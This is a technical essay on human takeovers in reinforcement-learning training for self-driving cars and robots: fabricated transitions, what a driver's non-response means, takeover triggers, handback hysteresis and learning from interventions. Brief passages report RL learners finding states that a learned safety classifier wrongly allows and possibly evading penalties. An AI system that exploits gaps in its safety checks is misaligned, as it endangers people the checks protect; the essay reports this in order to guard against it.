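*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides some evidence on what to store. It compares several ways of recording what happened when a safety check replaces the learner's unsafe action with a safe one. One pairs the learner's proposed action with the outcome of the safe action and subtracts a penalty, much like JIRL's fabricated transition. Another records the safe action as executed. A third stores both records, as JIRL does. In a simulated quadrotor stabilization task, averaged over five algorithms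 with ten runs each, the penalized record alone gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Storing the executed action, with or without the penalized record, made performance worse.

This seems to support keeping the fabricated transition and dropping the real one, but it may not apply to a safety driver. The replacement actions in this comparison were chosen at random from the safe ones, so copying them taught the learner little, while a skilled driver's corrections are worth learning from. The harm from storing executed actions was also especially clear with PPO, which is on-policy, and the paper recommends using such records only with off-policy algorithms, such as the one JIRL uses. The result suggests that a false next state need not ruin training when the penalty is suitable, although the paper warns that a penalty could fail if the learner finds an unintended way to avoid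 it.

The last option is to train the critic to prefer the driver's action directly. During a takeover, the training system adds this loss:

L = max(0, m − Q(s, a_b) + Q(s, a_rl))

The loss is zero once the critic's value for the driver's action exceeds its value for the learner's action by at least the margin m. At step 4, with a margin of 5 and the driver's action valued at 50.5, the loss would push the value of the learner's action down to 45.5 or lower. The formula doesn't use a next state, so none has to be made up.

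*Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, uses a loss of this kind. Their small robot car chose from a fixed set of 64 short paths, so the system could rank the human's choice above all the others. With continuous steering, it would have to compare the driver's action with a few samples from the learner's policy. The margin should shrink as the two actions get closer, or else step 5 would again force a large difference between −0.10 and −0.08. A preference also doesn't show how bad the learner's action was, beyond the margin the builder chose, and using it assumes that the driver was right, although a startled driver can oversteer.

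A reasonable design would keep the real transition and use a preference for every takeover step. It would add a terminal record only when a replay in a simulator shows that the learner's action would have caused a crash. This avoids inventing outcomes while still recording crashes at their true severity, but the simulator has to be accurate enough to predict those crashes reliably.

### What a Null can mean

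So far, Null has meant that an alert driver chose not to act. In practice, the loop can also receive a Null for other reasons. The driver may be looking at a phone. A remote operator may have received a request but not yet answered it, or no operator may be free. The connection may also have failed, so that an operator is responding but the car receives nothing.

The new test gives the learner control in every one of these cases. A broken connection therefore has the same effect as a confident driver, which is the opposite of what a safety system should do when a part fails. The remedy is to replace Null with several return codes:

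| Code | What has happened | Who drives | What training may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The human is sending commands | The human | The real transition and the preference |
| Watching | The human is alert and has not intervened | The learner | The real transition, and approval after a delay |
| Inattentive | Sensors show that the human is not watching | The learner briefly, while slowing down, then the default | The real transition only |
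| Pending | The system has asked for help and is waiting | The learner, while slowing down, until the timeout | The real transition only |
| Unavailable | Nobody can answer, or the timeout has passed | The default | The real transition only |
| Link lost | No status message has arrived | The default | The real transition only |

The system has to receive "Watching" as a message, because silence could mean either an alert driver or a broken cable. A remote operator's station could send a short status message several times a second. In a car, a camera that follows the driver's eyes and a sensor that detects hands on the wheel could do the same job. Neither proves that the driver is paying attention, because people can look at the road while thinking about something else, but they catch the obvious failures.

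### When a Null counts as approval

When the baseline returns Null, basic JIRL stores the learner's transition and uses the reward to judge the action, rather than treating the Null as approval. Other methods also learn from the human's inaction, so in those methods the meaning of Null affects the training data as well as who is in control.

Spencer and colleagues assume that the learner's behaviour is good enough as long as the human does not intervene. They mark the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad and the earlier ones as good. They compared this method with HG-DAgger, which learns only from the human's corrections, on a one-tenth-scale car at a right-hand turn. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with fewer human samples, 223 against 311. But its final policy swerved more, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217 against 0.0135, because most of its examples were abrupt recoveries. Spencer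 and colleagues' policy also learned from the steps without a takeover, which gave it examples of ordinary smooth driving.

So approval can be useful, but these experiments made it unusually easy to interpret. In simulation, the expert was a program that scored every action and intervened whenever the score crossed a threshold, so a Null always meant approval. On the real car, each run lasted at most 70 steps, too short for most people to get bored. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that supervising still requires alertness, and they leave the effects of an inconsistent human to a later study.

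Over a whole day of testing, the assumption is much weaker. If a driver looks away for three seconds while the system runs at ten steps per second, 30 steps count as approved even though the driver didn't see them. These mistakes don't average out like random noise, because the driver would often have taken over after seeing a bad action, while a bad action the driver missed goes into the data as an example of good driving. The learner then becomes more likely to repeat it, perhaps the next time the driver looks away. Only a Null from an attentive human should therefore count as approval.

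Even then, the system should wait before recording it. The driver in the six-step example was watching the whole time but was still deciding whether to act at steps 1 to 3, so the Nulls there were not approval of steering towards a barrier. Spencer and colleagues' rule would count all three steps as bad. They based the rule's length, 15 steps, mainly on how far ahead the car planned, which was usually much longer than the human's reaction time. A system that plans only one step at a time would need to base the length on the driver's reaction time instead. Either way, the system cannot label a step as good until enough time has passed without a takeover.

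Even when the driver is attentive, a Null does not show which steering angle they would have chosen, so approval should set a minimum for the action's value rather than make the action a target for imitation.

### The timeout and the default action

A "Pending" code needs a time limit, which the builder can calculate from the distance the car needs to stop. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour when the learner asks for help with an obstacle 60 metres ahead. With gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 32 metres to stop. That leaves 28 metres, or two seconds at constant speed. At 30 kilometres per hour, the limit would be almost six seconds. The limit has to cover the request, the human's decision and the reply, so two seconds is very little for a remote operator.

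The car should start slowing down as soon as it asks for help. The learner asked because it was uncertain, and a lower speed gives the human more time to respond and makes a mistake less serious. A fixed time limit for all speeds would be too long on a fast road or needlessly short in a car park.

When the limit passes, a default action takes over. The simplest is to stay in the lane and slow to a stop. A short, separate program that engineers can test thoroughly beforehand should control this action, because the default is meant to work without relying on the learner. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* offers some support, because a fixed failsafe action combined with a penalty was simple to implement and among the best-performing methods in its experiments. However, those experiments used a controller whose safety the team could verify with a mathematical model, and a car that stops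 in its lane has no such assurance. Stopping may be sensible on a test track and very dangerous on a railway crossing, so the default has to suit the place where the training happens.

The default action's transitions are real and can go into the replay buffer, but the system should not rank the default above the learner's action or treat it as a demonstration. When a car stops because nobody answered, that is not evidence that stopping was best. If a team with an unreliable connection treats every default stop as an expert correction, it could teach its car to stop whenever the signal is poor.

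## Deciding when the human takes over and hands back

In robot-gated training, the system needs a rule, called a *trigger* or *gate*, for when to call the driver. The system evaluates this rule while the learner is driving and the baseline is returning Null, so many published triggers cannot run.

### What each trigger needs to know

Many triggers come from variants of DAgger, an imitation learning method in which an expert supplies the correct action for each new situation the learner visits. According to *HG-DAgger*, by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, the original version tosses a weighted coin at every step to decide whether to execute the expert's action or the learner's.

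EnsembleDAgger, which inspired JIRL's switching test, replaces the coin flip with two checks. It trains several networks and lets the learner act only if they agree with each other and their average action is close to the expert's. The agreement check works with a safety driver, but the comparison with the expert's action fails on a Null, as JIRL's test does.

A likelihood rule has the same problem. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) analyses a rule that starts a takeover when the average log-probability the learner gives to the baseline's actions is too low.

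This failure can be hard to spot if the software stores Null as zero, because the trigger then treats it as "steer straight ahead". It calls the driver on every bend where the learner steers correctly, but does not call when the learner goes straight towards the outside of the bend. A policy cloned from the driver can supply the missing action, but the trigger then measures disagreement with the clone rather than the driver.

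Xue and colleagues propose a different trigger, TS2C, which compares values instead of actions. The baseline takes over if

V_b(s) − E[Q_b(s, a)] > ε

where V_b(s) is the future reward if the baseline drives from state s onwards, and Q_b(s, a) is the future reward if the learner takes action a now and the baseline drives afterwards. The average is over the learner's actions, and ε is the loss the builder will accept.

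In their example, a learner tries to overtake a slow vehicle, while a cautious baseline would stay behind it. An action comparison stops the learner every time, so it never completes an overtake. Suppose that staying behind is worth 40 and ε is 2. Starting to pull out on a clear road might be worth 39.5, because the baseline could still steer back, so the learner may continue. Pulling out in front of another car might be worth 5, so the baseline takes over.

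As published, TS2C still reads the baseline's action at every step, although its formula needs only the two value estimates, which a team could learn from recordings of the safety driver. But good drivers rarely do anything dangerous, so the recordings contain little evidence about the actions that the trigger has to stop. To cover more situations, Xue and colleagues add random noise to the baseline's actions during a warm-up period, which is easy with a program in a simulator but much less attractive with a person driving on a road.

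Other triggers use only the learner's uncertainty or a prediction of risk. SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict, from the current observation, whether the learner's action will be far from the expert's. ThriftyDAgger combines an estimate of how unfamiliar the situation is with an estimate of how likely the task is to fail. Neither needs a human action at the moment of decision. However, SafeDAgger's predictor needs human actions during training, and a safety driver supplies them only in demonstrations and takeovers, so its training data would include few examples of the harmless disagreements that the driver allowed.

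| What the trigger uses | Examples | What it needs from the baseline while the learner drives | Usable on demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance or likelihood of actions | JIRL, EnsembleDAgger | The current action | No |
| Difference in value | TS2C | A value function for the baseline | Only if the team can learn the values beforehand |
| Uncertainty or predicted risk | SafeDAgger, ThriftyDAgger | Nothing | Yes |
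| The driver's judgement | HG-DAgger | Continuous attention | Yes |

A trigger can also use a stability certificate, a mathematical test of whether the baseline can still recover the machine from its current state. However, the test requires a model of the machine.

### Leaving the decision to the driver

In HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), the learner drives until the human judges that the car has entered an unsafe state. The human then takes full control and decides when to hand it back. The system records the human's actions only during these takeovers, and trains the learner to imitate both these actions and an initial set of demonstrations.

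Kelly and colleagues chose uninterrupted takeovers because people drive badly when control keeps switching. If the car executes only some of a person's steering commands, the controls seem to lag. The person may respond by steering harder, which produces worse training data and can make the car unstable. Pilots have a similar problem when their overcorrections make an aircraft oscillate.

Tests of the method used a simulator and a real MG GS car. In both, the car had to weave between simulated stationary cars on a two-lane road. In the real car, one person saw the simulated road and took over by turning an auxiliary steering wheel, then pressed a button to return control. A separate safety driver monitored the actual vehicle. The person who decided when to take over for training was therefore not the last protection against a crash. In a team with only one driver, that person may not do both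 jobs as well.

Training started with 10,000 recorded actions from the expert, and five further rounds each added about 2,000 more. The last round added fewer because the learner was already avoiding the unsafe situations. Kelly and colleagues report that HG-DAgger learned from fewer examples than DAgger or behaviour cloning, was more stable during training and drove more like a human.

The method also learns a measure of when the final policy is likely to perform badly. The learner consists of several networks, and its *doubt* is

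d(o) = ‖diag(C)‖

where o is the learner's observation and C is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs. The diagonal contains the variance of each output, here steering and speed, and the doubt is the length of that list treated as a vector. If five networks propose steering angles of −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 and agree exactly on the speed, the variance of the steering is 0.04 and so is the doubt. A builder should put the outputs on comparable scales first, or a small disagreement about speed could outweigh a large one about steering.

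Each time the human takes over, the system records the doubt. After training, it sets a threshold τ to the average of the last quarter of the recorded values, because the policy at those takeovers was similar to the final one. If there were eight takeovers and the last two occurred at doubts of 0.03 and 0.05, τ would be 0.04.

Kelly and colleagues use τ to assess the trained policy and suggest that a later system could use it to switch to a safer controller. It would be a lenient trigger because it is an average, which will generally miss many of the takeovers it was calculated from. In the example, a threshold of 0.04 would have missed the takeover at 0.03. A lower value, such as one that would have caught 95% of the late takeovers, would make a better trigger, but the builder would then need to check how often it calls the driver unnecessarily.

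### A trigger based on predicted risk

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, present a robot-gated method called SAGE that calculates risk from the state and the learner's proposed action. Several networks predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation, such as a collision. The system combines these predictions into a risk score:

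F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂

Here ĉ is the predicted chance of a violation, σ̂ is the uncertainty of the prediction and β sets their relative weight. The expert takes over when F exceeds a threshold τ, which depends on how well the networks have predicted recent events:

τ = τ_max − ρ(τ_max − τ_min)

The term ρ is the average of recent prediction errors, scaled here between 0 and 1. When the networks keep making wrong predictions, the car is probably somewhere unfamiliar, so the threshold falls.

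Suppose β is 0.5, the chance of a violation is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.2. The risk score is then 0.25. The threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.6. On a familiar road where ρ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.56 and the learner keeps driving. On an unfamiliar road where ρ is 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.24 and the expert takes over.

Hu and colleagues trained the method on driving scenarios from Waymo's public dataset, including some they had altered to make other vehicles behave dangerously. On 100 dangerous test scenarios, the trained policy collided in 13.2%, compared with 43.8% for plain soft actor-critic and 29.0% for an earlier method that also predicts risk. These figures are for the whole method, which also penalizes predicted risk during training, so they do not show how much the trigger contributed. The expert was a separately trained policy that could respond at any step, a considerable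 advantage over a human.

The formula for uncertainty averages each network's uncertainty about its own prediction and ignores how much the predictions differ, so σ̂ is low even if five networks confidently predict five different futures. A builder should add the spread between the predictions, which is what HG-DAgger's doubt measures.

Abouelazm and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which the learner requests help when its uncertainty exceeds a chosen percentile of the values in a moving window. This avoids having to guess a threshold before training. But if the chosen percentile is the 90th and uncertainty has stopped falling, about 10% of steps will exceed the threshold however good the learner has become. The request rate then depends partly on the chosen percentile, so it can't serve as evidence of progress.

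### A classifier trained on the human's decisions

In 2017, William Saunders and colleagues tried to reduce human work by training a classifier to copy a person's decisions to intervene. The person watched a learner play Atari games for about four hours and blocked actions that would have led to a catastrophe, which the team defined separately for each game. In Pong, for example, it was moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen. The classifier then replaced the person for the rest of training.

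In Pong and Space Invaders, the classifier blocked every catastrophe without stopping the learner from improving. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, it reduced the number of catastrophes but did not eliminate them, because the learner found situations in which the classifier wrongly allowed a fatal action. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their approach would need an infeasible amount of human labour in more complex environments.

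The Road Runner failure is relevant to any learned trigger because reinforcement learning searches for actions that earn more reward, and an unsafe shortcut that the trigger overlooks can earn a lot of it. Testing the trigger on situations from an earlier version of the learner will not reveal the gaps that a later version finds. The human therefore needs to keep watching after the trigger is in use, and the team needs to retrain the trigger on the cases it missed.

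### Choosing between a human and a robot gate

A human who decides when to take over can respond to things the learner cannot detect. For example, a driver may recognise that a child is about to run after a ball, even if the learner's camera shows an empty road. This approach also needs no numerical threshold, but the human must watch constantly. Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a human cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

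A robot gate, which decides when to request human help, can monitor every step for hours without lapses, and one operator might be able to help several machines. But a learner that is confident and wrong may not trigger a request, and the operator may not be ready when one comes.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compared takeovers chosen by a human with automatic switching on seven tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a towel or packing a box. The initial policies succeeded 30.9% of the time on average. After two rounds of training on takeovers chosen by a human, the average was 68.6%, with about 180 seconds of extra operator control per task. With automatic switching, the average was 80.0%, with about 123 seconds of extra control per task.

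This is good evidence that automatic switching can produce useful training data, but much weaker evidence about safety, because the worst outcome was a failed packing task. The human gate also did slightly better on two of the seven tasks. The times count only how long the operator was in control, so they do not measure how much watching either method saved.

For a car, it makes sense to let the driver take over at any moment and also have the system alert the driver when its own trigger fires. Confidence-Based Autonomy, an older method, combined the two. Kelly and colleagues objected that requests from the learner would bring back the frequent switching they wanted to avoid, but a minimum length for each takeover would prevent most of this switching. A larger concern is that the driver may start relying on the alert and pay less attention, so the team should measure how often the driver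 takes over before the alert sounds.

### When a takeover gives useful training data

The timing of a takeover also determines what the learner practises. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TimelyDAgger* with a simulated robot that opens a drawer, picks up an object and puts it in place. They changed the object's orientation so that only the grasp became harder, then trained copies of the same policy on expert data from six different takeover times, giving each copy the same number of expert actions.

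The retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over immediately and 78% of the time when the expert took over at step 80. If the expert takes over early, much of the data shows the drawer being opened, which the policy can already do. If the expert takes over very late, they first have to undo the policy's mistake and may never demonstrate the correct approach.

TimelyDAgger adjusts its trigger to find a time between these extremes. The robot's policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The system compares the model's internal features with those from successful demonstrations and requests help when they differ by more than a threshold θ. The expert then finishes the attempt, and the system looks at the expert's first few actions:

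- If the expert reverses the robot's last movement, the request was probably late, so y = 1.
- If there was no reversal and the policy would have done almost the same as the expert, the request was probably early, so y = −1.
- In any other case, y = 0.

The new threshold is θ exp(−ηy), where θ is the current threshold, η sets the size of the adjustment, and y is 1 for a late request and −1 for an early one. If θ is 2 and η is 0.1, a late request lowers the threshold to about 1.81, and an early one raises it to about 2.21. This works with on-demand access because both comparisons happen after the expert has taken control.

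Zhao and colleagues tested 15 combinations of tasks and models, and TimelyDAgger gave the highest success rate after training in 13. Its "human-gated" competitor was a program that waited for a predefined sign of failure, so the comparison is little evidence of how TimelyDAgger would perform against an attentive person who anticipates trouble. TimelyDAgger also came first on a real robot that had to insert a cable, but Zhao and colleagues report selected sequences of 30 trials, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

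The adjustment rule would need changing for a car. It raises the takeover threshold whenever the expert agrees with the learner, to let the learner continue for longer, because agreement adds little to the training data. But on a road, a takeover that looks unnecessary afterwards may have been a reasonable precaution. The rule also leaves the threshold unchanged after an attempt with no takeover, even if the attempt failed, so a threshold too high to catch a failure isn't corrected after that failure. A builder should cap the threshold and lower it after any missed danger, including one that only the safety driver noticed.

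### Handing control back

If a single threshold decides both when the human takes over and when the learner resumes, small fluctuations in the score near that threshold will switch control back and forth. For example, the system might call the human when the learner's uncertainty is above 0.50 and return control as soon as it is not.

The usual solution is *hysteresis*, which means that the condition for returning control is stricter than the condition for keeping it. In this example, a takeover starts above 0.50 but ends only after two consecutive scores below 0.35:

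| Step | Uncertainty | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | Learner | Learner |
| 2 | 0.52 | Human | Human |
| 3 | 0.48 | Learner | Human |
| 4 | 0.53 | Human | Human |
| 5 | 0.47 | Learner | Human |
| 6 | 0.51 | Human | Human |
| 7 | 0.42 | Learner | Human |
| 8 | 0.34 | Learner | Human |
| 9 | 0.31 | Learner | Learner |
| 10 | 0.40 | Learner | Learner |

With one threshold, control changes six times. At ten steps per second, the six changes happen within half a second, and the human gets three turns of a tenth of a second each. With separate thresholds, control changes twice, and the human drives for seven consecutive steps. The score of 0.40 at step 10 does not start another takeover because it is below 0.50.

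AutoIntervene uses this approach with two scores. One measures how closely the camera images match those from successful attempts, and the other measures how far the proposed movement is from the movements in those attempts. While the policy is in control, a score counts as bad if it would rank among the worst 5% of scores from a separate set of successful demonstrations. To regain control, the policy must score outside the worst 30%. A switch in either direction requires two consecutive results that support it.

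The second check matters because, by construction, 5% of the image checks would fail even during a successful demonstration. At five checks per second, acting on a single failed check would call the human about once every four seconds.

While the policy is in control, AutoIntervene looks for matches near the current stage of the task. During a takeover, it searches every stage because the operator may complete part of the task or move the objects. The policy keeps proposing movements without executing them, and the system uses these to determine whether the policy is ready to continue.

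Tang and Zhi tested handovers by moving a box 5 centimetres so that the robot failed to grasp its lid. In ten such runs, AutoIntervene called the operator after every failure and returned control correctly every time. It made no unnecessary calls in ten normal runs. Their version of RND-DAgger, which uses one threshold for the novelty of the situation, detected 80% of the failures, but only 16% of its calls were valid. When it waited longer before returning control, some of its handbacks were valid, but most were still wrong.

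They also adapted LazyDAgger, a method designed to reduce switching, which returns control once the learner's action is close enough to the human's. It detected 40% of the failures. It never returned control correctly, because the two actions stayed far apart while the human was recovering from the mistake. This comparison covers one task and one type of disturbance, and different settings might have helped the older methods. Still, it suggests that agreement with the human is a poor condition for handing back control when there are several good ways to recover.

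Fixed takeover and waiting periods can also prevent rapid switching. Abouelazm and colleagues tested several lengths with a rule-based expert at simulated junctions. In fairly dense traffic, the trained policy succeeded 67.3% of the time when the expert took over for one step at a time, almost the same as the 67.0% without an expert. Success rose to 73.5% when each takeover lasted five steps and the learner then had to wait five steps before another request. The longer takeovers showed the learner more of each manoeuvre.

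More help was not always better. Letting the expert drive for up to 75% of training lowered success to 64.2%. An early handback rule raised it again to 72.1%. This rule estimates the probability that the learner's action is now better than the expert's, and returns control when

P > λρ^t

where t is the number of steps since the takeover began. Since ρ is less than 1, the required probability falls as the takeover continues. With both λ and ρ at 0.9, it drops below 0.5 after six steps, so the learner can regain control even when its action is probably worse. A car needs a fixed minimum, well above 0.5.

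The waiting period should block only automatic requests, never the driver's own takeovers. Separate thresholds and waiting periods do not prevent a slower cycle in which the human rescues the car, the learner regains control and then makes the same mistake. If that happens two or three times in the same place, the system should stop the attempt and let the learner train on the data before trying again.

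In a car, the system should not return control to the learner automatically just because the score is good, since the driver may still be avoiding something the score does not cover. It can show that the learner is ready and wait for the driver to press a button, as in HG-DAgger. In AutoIntervene, the operator's control arms move with the robot while the policy is in charge, so they are already in the right position when the operator takes over. A remote driver's steering wheel should follow the car's steering for the same reason.

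### Training an agent to manage takeovers

In some recent systems, a second learned controller handles most interventions. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close a robot is to completing its task and intervenes when this estimate stops rising for several steps. A brief drop does not trigger an intervention, because a robot often has to move away from an object before trying again. During an intervention, a separate recovery policy guides the robot towards a promising state from an earlier attempt.

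On five real tasks, average success was 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, a method in which a human makes all the corrections. The share of training steps under human control was 14.6%, compared with 34.3% for HIL-SERL. In a test on two of the tasks, removing the memory of promising states hardly affected the trigger's accuracy but lowered success from 95% to 85%, so good timing was not enough without a good recovery. The trigger would need adapting for driving, because a car waiting at a red light is behaving correctly even though it makes no progress.

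UniIntervene trains its trigger before online training begins, so the trigger can become outdated as the learner improves. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains the intervention agent alongside the learner. At each decision, the agent chooses one of three controllers: the learner, a controller that steers back towards a successful demonstration, or a program that follows a scripted plan. The chosen controller runs for a limited stretch. The agent receives the task reward minus a penalty for using assistance and for long stretches, so it learns when to intervene and when to stop.

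An agent that relied on the scripted plan would never discover that the learner had improved. The system therefore reserves periods in which the learner has to act without automatic help. The next period is longer if the learner makes enough progress and stays close enough to the demonstrated path several times in a row, and shorter if it behaves unsafely.

In a ring-moving task, the learner's share of control rose from about 36% to 91% during training, and its success rate rose from zero to 88%. Across five tasks, average success was 89.7%, and humans controlled only 0.77% of the training steps. Some form of intervention was still active for 56% of the steps, almost all of it automatic help from the two assisting controllers.

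The scripted plan seems to have mattered more than the learned timing. In Lin and colleagues' test, success fell to zero on both tasks without the plan. Replacing the learned timing with fixed probabilities reduced success only from 88% to 75% on one task and from 85% to 80% on the other. Each task had 60 evaluation attempts, so the drop from 85% to 80% is a difference of three attempts.

The agent also cannot choose the human as one of its controllers. Human takeover remains a separate safety override, and most takeovers happened early in training, when the learner could still enter unsafe states. The 0.77% therefore measures only how much the human steered, and someone still had to watch and be ready to take over.

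## Learning from the actions the human takes

Each takeover produces a short recording of the human's driving, no matter who starts it. These recordings are scarce and come mostly from difficult places. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning from Human Driving* that their base system drove well on most straight roads, so a human had to step in only at junctions and in turns. A recording from a junction shows how to get out of trouble there but not how to hold a steady line on an open road, so the learner needs another source of examples for that.

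### Why takeover steps get lost

Suppose a training session lasts 10,000 steps and the human drives for 500 of them. Training normally draws small random batches from the replay buffer, so a batch of 100 steps will contain about five takeover steps and 95 of the learner's own. After 1,000 batches, the system has used each step about ten times, regardless of how informative the step was.

A common remedy is to keep the takeover steps in a separate buffer and draw half of each batch from it. Over the same 1,000 batches, the system then uses each takeover step about 100 times and each of the learner's steps about five times. Before rounding, each takeover step has 19 times the weight of a learner's step.

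The extra weight on takeover steps can change the learned action considerably. Suppose the data for one bend contain 40 takeover steps with steering of −0.3 and 160 learner steps with steering of −0.1. A policy trained to minimize squared error, with every step weighted equally, will learn the average, −0.14. With the extra weight, it will learn about −0.27.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, saw the problem in simulated driving. Their learner sometimes failed to accelerate at the start of an attempt, even though the human had demonstrated this several times, because each demonstration lasted only a moment. In CARLA, their method completed 73% of test attempts with half-and-half batches and 33% without them. The human also supplied fewer than half as many steps when the batches were not balanced, so balancing may not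 explain the whole difference.

Balancing takeover steps against learner steps needs a cap on the weight of each takeover step, because a single startled swerve could otherwise have a large effect on the policy. Without a cap, if the human drives only 50 of 100,000 steps, each takeover step gets 1,999 times the weight of a learner step, and a batch of 100 uses each takeover step about once.

In the null version of JIRL, balancing should apply only to real transitions. Every takeover step also produces a fabricated transition, so giving takeovers extra weight would also multiply the false next states. Balancing also conflicts with Dey and colleagues' condition for reaching the best policy, which is that training eventually uses only the learner's own driving. A builder who wants the learner to outperform the human driver should reduce the human's share of each batch once takeovers become rare.

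### Copying the takeovers

The simplest way to use the recordings is plain imitation, as in HG-DAgger, which trains the policy to minimise the average of

‖π(s) − a_b‖²

where a_b is the human's action in state s. HG-DAgger discards the learner's own steps, which led to the swerving in the right-hand turn test described earlier. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, show that a policy can copy the human's recoveries perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the next takeover.

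Discarding the learner's steps can also make training unstable. The retrained policy may behave quite differently from the one the human supervised and then make new mistakes that the recorded takeovers do not cover (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*).

Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps both kinds of step and takes equal numbers of each. For a takeover step (s_I, a_I) and a learner step (s_R, a_R), the loss is

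‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²

The first term changes the policy where the human intervened, and the second keeps it from changing much elsewhere by making it copy its own earlier actions.

Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a rod and insert it into a ring. An operator recorded 30 demonstrations and then supervised three rounds of training. IWR reached a success rate of 87.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same method with uniform sampling and 75.3% for HG-DAgger. After the first round, IWR was at 84.0%, while HG-DAgger was at 57.3%, about the same as the starting policy.

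IWR also reached 87.3% when trained on the data collected with HG-DAgger, so its advantage came mainly from how it used the data rather than from better takeovers. On a coffee-making task with three operators, IWR averaged 87.5% and HG-DAgger 69.6%. All these figures come from the best saved version of each policy, so they somewhat overstate every method's performance.

IWR's main weakness is that it copies the learner's actions right up to the takeover. In the earlier example of a car drifting towards a barrier, it would copy all three steps that steered the wrong way, though with less weight than the driver's correction. Copying such mistakes is riskier for a car, which may crash, than for a robot arm, which can usually try again.

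Shi and colleagues also use imitation, with a network that learns both the human's actions and the probability P that a human should take over. The system then executes

P × (learned human action) + (1 − P) × (base system's action)

In CARLA, this raised the driving scores of three base systems by 32 to 47%. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for infractions. These gains are relative to systems without the human corrections, so they do not show that this method uses takeovers better than IWR does.

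Blending the two actions can also cause problems around obstacles. If the base system steers −0.4 to pass on the left and the learned human action is 0.4 to pass on the right, a P of 0.5 sends the car straight toward the obstacle. Switching to one action or the other would avoid this.

### Using the steps without a takeover

Spencer and colleagues' Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) adds examples of what to avoid by labeling the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad. It labels earlier steps as good enough.

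EIL learns a cost Q(s,a) for each action, and the policy chooses the action with the lowest cost. This is the reverse of the critic in JIRL, for which higher values are better. With B as the threshold between acceptable and bad, the losses are:

- for a good-enough step, max(0, Q(s,a) − B)
- for a bad step, max(0, B − Q(s,a))
- for a takeover step, the sum of max(0, Q(s,a_b) − Q(s,a′)) over every other available action a′

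Suppose B is 0 and the model gives a cost of −0.4 to the learner's last action before a takeover. The loss is 0.4, and training raises the cost. An accepted action with the same cost has no loss, so training does not adjust its cost. The learner may later choose a different action with an even lower cost. IWR would instead train the policy to imitate the accepted action.

The losses as printed have no margin. A model that gives every action a cost of exactly B has zero loss on all three, but it gives the policy no basis for choosing between actions. A builder should add a margin, so that the costs of acceptable actions have to be clearly below B and those of bad actions clearly above it.

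On the real car, behaviour cloning still collided at the corner after 24 full demonstrations, which contained more than five times as many human steps as EIL needed. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily a programmed expert took over. The best results came from an expert between an eager one, which kept the learner out of varied situations it could have learned from, and a passive one, which gave it too few corrections.

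EIL judges each step separately, so the builder has to decide in advance how many steps before a takeover count as bad.

### One update of proxy value propagation

Peng and colleagues' method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), avoids setting that number by letting the critic carry the human's judgement back to earlier steps. It uses no task reward. At each takeover step, it trains the critic with this loss:

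(Q(s,a_b) − 1)² + (Q(s,a_rl) + 1)²

This pulls the value of the human's action towards 1 and the value of the learner's rejected action, a_rl, towards −1. For every executed action, with or without a takeover, PVP adds

(Q(s,a) − γ Q(s′, π(s′)))²

This is the critic's usual update, known as *temporal-difference learning*, with the reward removed.

Take step 4 of the barrier example, where the driver steered −0.30 and the learner would have steered −0.10. Suppose the critic initially prefers the learner's action, and one update moves each value halfway to its label:

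| Action at step 4 | Value before | Label | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's, −0.30 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Learner's, −0.10 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.3 |

The critic now gives the driver's action a higher value, and the policy will move towards it. The next update carries these values back to step 3, where the learner was still driving and steered towards the barrier. The target for that action depends on what the policy would do at step 4. If it would still choose −0.10, the target is 0.99 × −0.3, or about −0.30. If it has already learned to choose −0.30, the target is 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59.

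Under PVP, the steps before a takeover count as bad only while the learner would repeat the mistake that followed, whereas EIL would mark them as bad permanently. This makes sense for PVP if the learner can now recover reliably, although a cautious builder may still not want a car that approaches barriers and swerves away.

PVP also avoids a problem with JIRL's fabricated transition, which valued the crash almost as highly as the driver's action. PVP labels the driver's action +1 and the learner's −1, and the label loss can be computed without knowing where the learner's action would have led. However, an action that would have scraped a tyre gets the same −1 as one that would have caused a serious crash.

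Without a reward, the learner can be attracted to places where the human had to intervene. With γ at 0.99, a value of 1 fades to about 0.37 over 100 steps, so a state just before a takeover can have a higher value than a quiet stretch of road once the learner has copied the human's response. Peng and colleagues found that takeovers declined during training, so this effect did not dominate in their experiments. A team should still check whether the learner keeps returning to the same places.

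In the driving simulator MetaDrive, turning off temporal-difference learning reduced test success from 86% to 22%. In CARLA, discarding the learner's own steps reduced it from 73% to 33%. The values therefore need to spread beyond the takeovers, through the steps the learner drives itself. Most of these variants were run only once because each run needed a person to supervise it, so the exact differences are uncertain.

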